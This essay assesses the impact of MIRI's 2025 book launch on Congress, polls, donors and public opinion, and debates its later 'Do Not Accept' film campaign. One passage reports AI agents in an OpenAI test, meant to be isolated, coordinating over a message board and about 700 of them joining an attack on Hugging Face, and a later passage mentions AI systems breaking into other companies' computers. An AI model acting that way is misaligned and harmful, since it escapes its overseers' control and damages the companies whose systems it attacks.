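The weakest sign of success came from MIRI's staff, who found in conversation that friends and strangers were much more aware of the danger than before, and more receptive when they had heard about it from sources they already trusted. But the friends would have heard about the book from the staff, and strangers are often polite about other people's work. The staff had also just spent most of a year on the launch and must have wanted it to work.

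The feedback from Congress is stronger evidence because it came from the people MIRI most wanted to reach, and they credited the book directly. Several members told MIRI that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, and MIRI felt that its meetings with policymakers were much more productive than a year earlier. However, MIRI didn't identify the members, and politicians often tell visitors that their work has been helpful. The better meetings may be partly due to MIRI's governance team, whose reports some people in government also admired. MIRI added that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action.

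Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026, according to MIRI's anniversary post. Anyone can check this, unlike the private remarks, and it means Sherman thought the book was worth showing to colleagues. It doesn't show whether the book changed his mind, since he may already have agreed with it.

There is also some testimony from outside MIRI, though it comes from an ally, an advocate who had come to think that some people in government would now listen to scientists. The advocate's essay, *Today might be my last birthday*, lists several things that make it easier to get officials' attention, including the book's endorsements, a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of scientists, and Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize. If this is typical, the endorsements may have helped more with officials than with book buyers. They probably also cost MIRI much less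 than the advertising.

### What the polls can show

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argued that regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it, and that even unpopular proposals benefit from being part of the debate. A good way to test the launch would therefore be to ask people the same questions about superintelligence before and after September 2025, and whether they had heard of the book. MIRI cited no such survey, and no pollster seems to have published one.

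The available polls do not measure whether the publicity achieved its aims. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, had found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. This is discouraging for MIRI, but extinction could still rank last even if twice as many people feared it as a year earlier.

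MIRI's later campaign website, *Do not accept*, cites a POLITICO poll on AI and the risk to humanity. The pollster interviewed people on September 13–15, 2026, almost exactly a year after the book's publication. The interviews began five days after a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, resigned with a widely reported public warning. Even a large rise in concern since 2025 could therefore have come mostly from that week's news rather than the book.

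### What else moved opinion

The researcher was Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the prediction but called Coxon the "media darling of the moment". Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a critical essay about the community around Yudkowsky, wrote that readers who had recently begun to worry about AI and the end of the world were probably worried because of Coxon's letter. That is also a guess, but Duncan knows the community's history and could easily have blamed the book instead.

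Other groups had been campaigning since soon after the launch. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit larger than MIRI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement had more than 1,300 signatories, according to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. In February 2026 the institute's *FLI Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* announced a national campaign for AI regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the institute had also funded 30 projects by people making videos and other content about AI safety. By April, the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the same danger, had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

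News of AIs escaping their developers' control probably did more than any of these campaigns to convince people that it could happen. In a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet set up a message board, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MIRI's campaign website puts this story first.

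The book may still have helped journalists and officials who had read it understand the events of 2026, and it gave producers two authors to call. A before-and-after poll couldn't isolate this kind of influence, because it would appear late and mixed with other causes. But the same argument could be made for a book that had no influence, so it isn't evidence that the money was well spent.

### The dispute over proof

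Under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter who had asked for budgets by project also asked what the projects had achieved. The commenter suspected that MIRI kept its work quiet because publishing it could be dangerous, and thought this secrecy might be acceptable to a few large donors but seemed a poor way to raise money from the public.

A MIRI employee replied that secrecy wasn't the main reason, and that MIRI looks for donors who accept that many of its experiments will fail, with "the occasional home run". The employee wrote that people who want to buy a specific, known product should send MIRI less money, and that their hesitation is valid.

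The commenter wasn't satisfied, and asked which projects had been big successes and how MIRI could tell that they had met their goals and that the goals were worth meeting. The commenter also asked which failures had been reasonable bets, and pointed out that several other charities change projects often but still have to answer such questions to get money from donors who care about effectiveness.

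Speaking personally, the employee said the book "feels like a slam dunk", as MIRI's early theoretical work on how intelligent agents reason had been at the time. The employee said a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee added that people at MIRI seem to be fairly accurate when they estimate a project's chance of working, and that the book showed MIRI could succeed at something it had never tried before.

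The employee is right that donors shouldn't demand direct proof of benefit for everything. If the book's main benefit is that a few officials take a treaty seriously in 2028, nobody could have measured it in December 2025. A charity that funds only what it can measure would tend to choose advertisements that produce clicks over private meetings with legislators, even where the meetings matter more.

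But the commenter had asked how MIRI could tell which projects were successes, and the employee gave only a verdict on the book. That verdict could mean that the book sold well, that it changed minds, or that it was a good idea whatever happened. Outsiders also can't check the claim about accurate forecasts, because MIRI didn't publish its forecasts for the launch. Before publication, MIRI could have written down what it expected in sales, interviews and meetings, and what result would have disappointed it. It could also have put a few questions in a national poll before and after September, probably for a small fraction of the advertising budget. Neither step would have limited MIRI's freedom to try strange things.

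Another commenter thought MIRI's request called for "a high level of scrutiny", because it was asking for $6M to $10M that might otherwise help the world's poorest people, farm animals or other AI safety groups, and it wanted to use the money to influence national policy. That seems fair for any organization asking for such sums, and it applies even if the book did well, because another project might have done better.

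### What the fundraiser says about the book

The fundraiser gives the best indication of what donors thought. MIRI wanted to raise $6M by the end of 2025, with $4.4M coming from donors and $1.6M from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that had offered to match other donations up to that amount. Donors gave just over $1.8M, about 41% of their target, which secured the whole match and brought the total to about $3.4M. This left MIRI well short of its goal of raising its reserves from 15 months of spending to 24.

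The fundraiser's result doesn't show that the launch went poorly, because there are too many other explanations. MIRI hadn't run a fundraiser for six years, so nobody knows what it would have raised without the book. Some past donors may have disliked its move away from research, however well the book was doing. Others may have thought that an organization with $10M in the bank could wait. MIRI also admitted that its $6M target was ambitious.

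The match also affected the total. Each dollar donated brought MIRI a second one until donors had given $1.6M. Donations ended only slightly above that amount. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the matching offer may have influenced donors more than their opinions of the book did.

A fundraiser is a poor measure of new readers' opinions. The book was supposed to make them understand the danger and press their governments to act, and a reader who called a senator would have done what MIRI wanted without donating. MIRI also depends heavily on a few rich people for money. Dustin Moskovitz's later gift was more than five times what donors gave in the fundraiser, but it is no better as evidence that the book had persuaded the public.

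### The charge that such publicity inflames opinion

Some critics think publicity like MIRI's has an effect, but a harmful one. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed doomers' incendiary rhetoric.

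The newspaper adds that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. This doesn't establish that the book led to the attack. The article doesn't describe the posts' contents, and someone already frightened or angry about AI is likely to read and write about a bestseller on the subject.

MIRI asks its supporters for ordinary political action. On its 2026 page for volunteers, it calls for an international pause on frontier AI development and suggests contacting elected representatives and pledging to join a march in Washington, which will take place only if 100,000 people pledge. Still, "everyone dies" is a frightening message whatever follows it, and it can frighten people more than its writers intend. But if the message is true, leaving it out to keep the public calm would be far worse, so whether it is fair to criticize the message for frightening people partly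 depends on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

Sacks and Lehane also have an interest in the matter, though that doesn't make them wrong. Sacks has started a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections) to work on AI policy, and Lehane works for a company that MIRI wants governments to restrain. Marcus's objection is harder to attribute to self-interest. He is a longtime critic of AI companies who argues that AI is already doing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse.

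Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarized the field. Hickok said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. In the same article, Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute took the opposite view, describing AI as the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. So the divide may not follow party lines, at least not yet, but politicians from both parties can agree to regulate AI companies without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

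### What MIRI did next

MIRI acted as if it thought the launch had worked. In a December 2025 hiring notice, it said the book's success had created an "opportunity to push through a lot of doors that have cracked open". It was expanding its communications team even though it didn't yet know how much money it would have.

On the book's first anniversary, September 16, 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and a colleague posted a review of the year on LessWrong and gave away 1,000 Amazon e-books, inviting readers to send copies to friends and relatives. If MIRI paid about $15 for each, the giveaway cost roughly $15,000, or 4% of what it had spent on advertising in 2025. The free copies could reach people who would never have preordered the book. Much of the review described AI systems that had broken into other companies' computers, which supported the book's argument more strongly than endorsements did.

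In November 2026, MIRI returned to paid publicity with "Do Not Accept", a campaign made with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign presents the AI race as a contract that nobody has read. Its website lists terms that the public is supposedly accepting, including that developers don't understand how their systems work, that they keep breaking their safety commitments, and that superintelligence "will very likely kill everyone". Visitors can watch a film and add their names to say that they don't accept. MIRI also planned to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

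This time MIRI could measure at least part of the response by comparing sign-ups in New York with those in cities where it hasn't advertised, because the website counts each person once and records their town. A signature is a much weaker commitment than buying and reading a book, but it is closer to the public demand for regulation that MIRI's strategy calls for.

The film soon met with objections on LessWrong. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) was glad that MIRI was investing in communications but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. rcc objected that neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and that some viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's new name for AI. The film also made viewers sad about human extinction, which almost everyone already opposes, and asked them to stop superintelligence without explaining how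 it would lead to extinction. Viewers would have to visit the website to find out, and rcc thought that few would do so because of an advertisement claiming that scientists were trying to kill them.

One defender, Caleb Biddulph, answered that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from films like *The Terminator*. He thought there were plenty of intellectual introductions to AI safety, and that many people respond better to an emotional appeal followed by arguments. rcc agreed about emotional appeals in general but said most people's idea of AI comes from bad customer service chatbots, which makes *The Terminator* seem very far away.

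This is a more serious problem than the disputes over the wording of the book's posters. A film that stands alone can't leave the argument to a book, as a poster can, so it has to include the missing step or rely on viewers learning it from the news. After the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's interviews, some viewers may have learned it that way, as another defender, Seth Herd, suggested.

Herd also argued that any advertising is better than none, because people take the absence of advertisements as a sign that few care about an issue, and that MIRI could "push ahead and adjust later". People may draw that conclusion, but Herd ignored the price of the advertisements. Money for cinema advertising could instead pay for more meetings in Congress, where MIRI had its best evidence that the book had made a difference.
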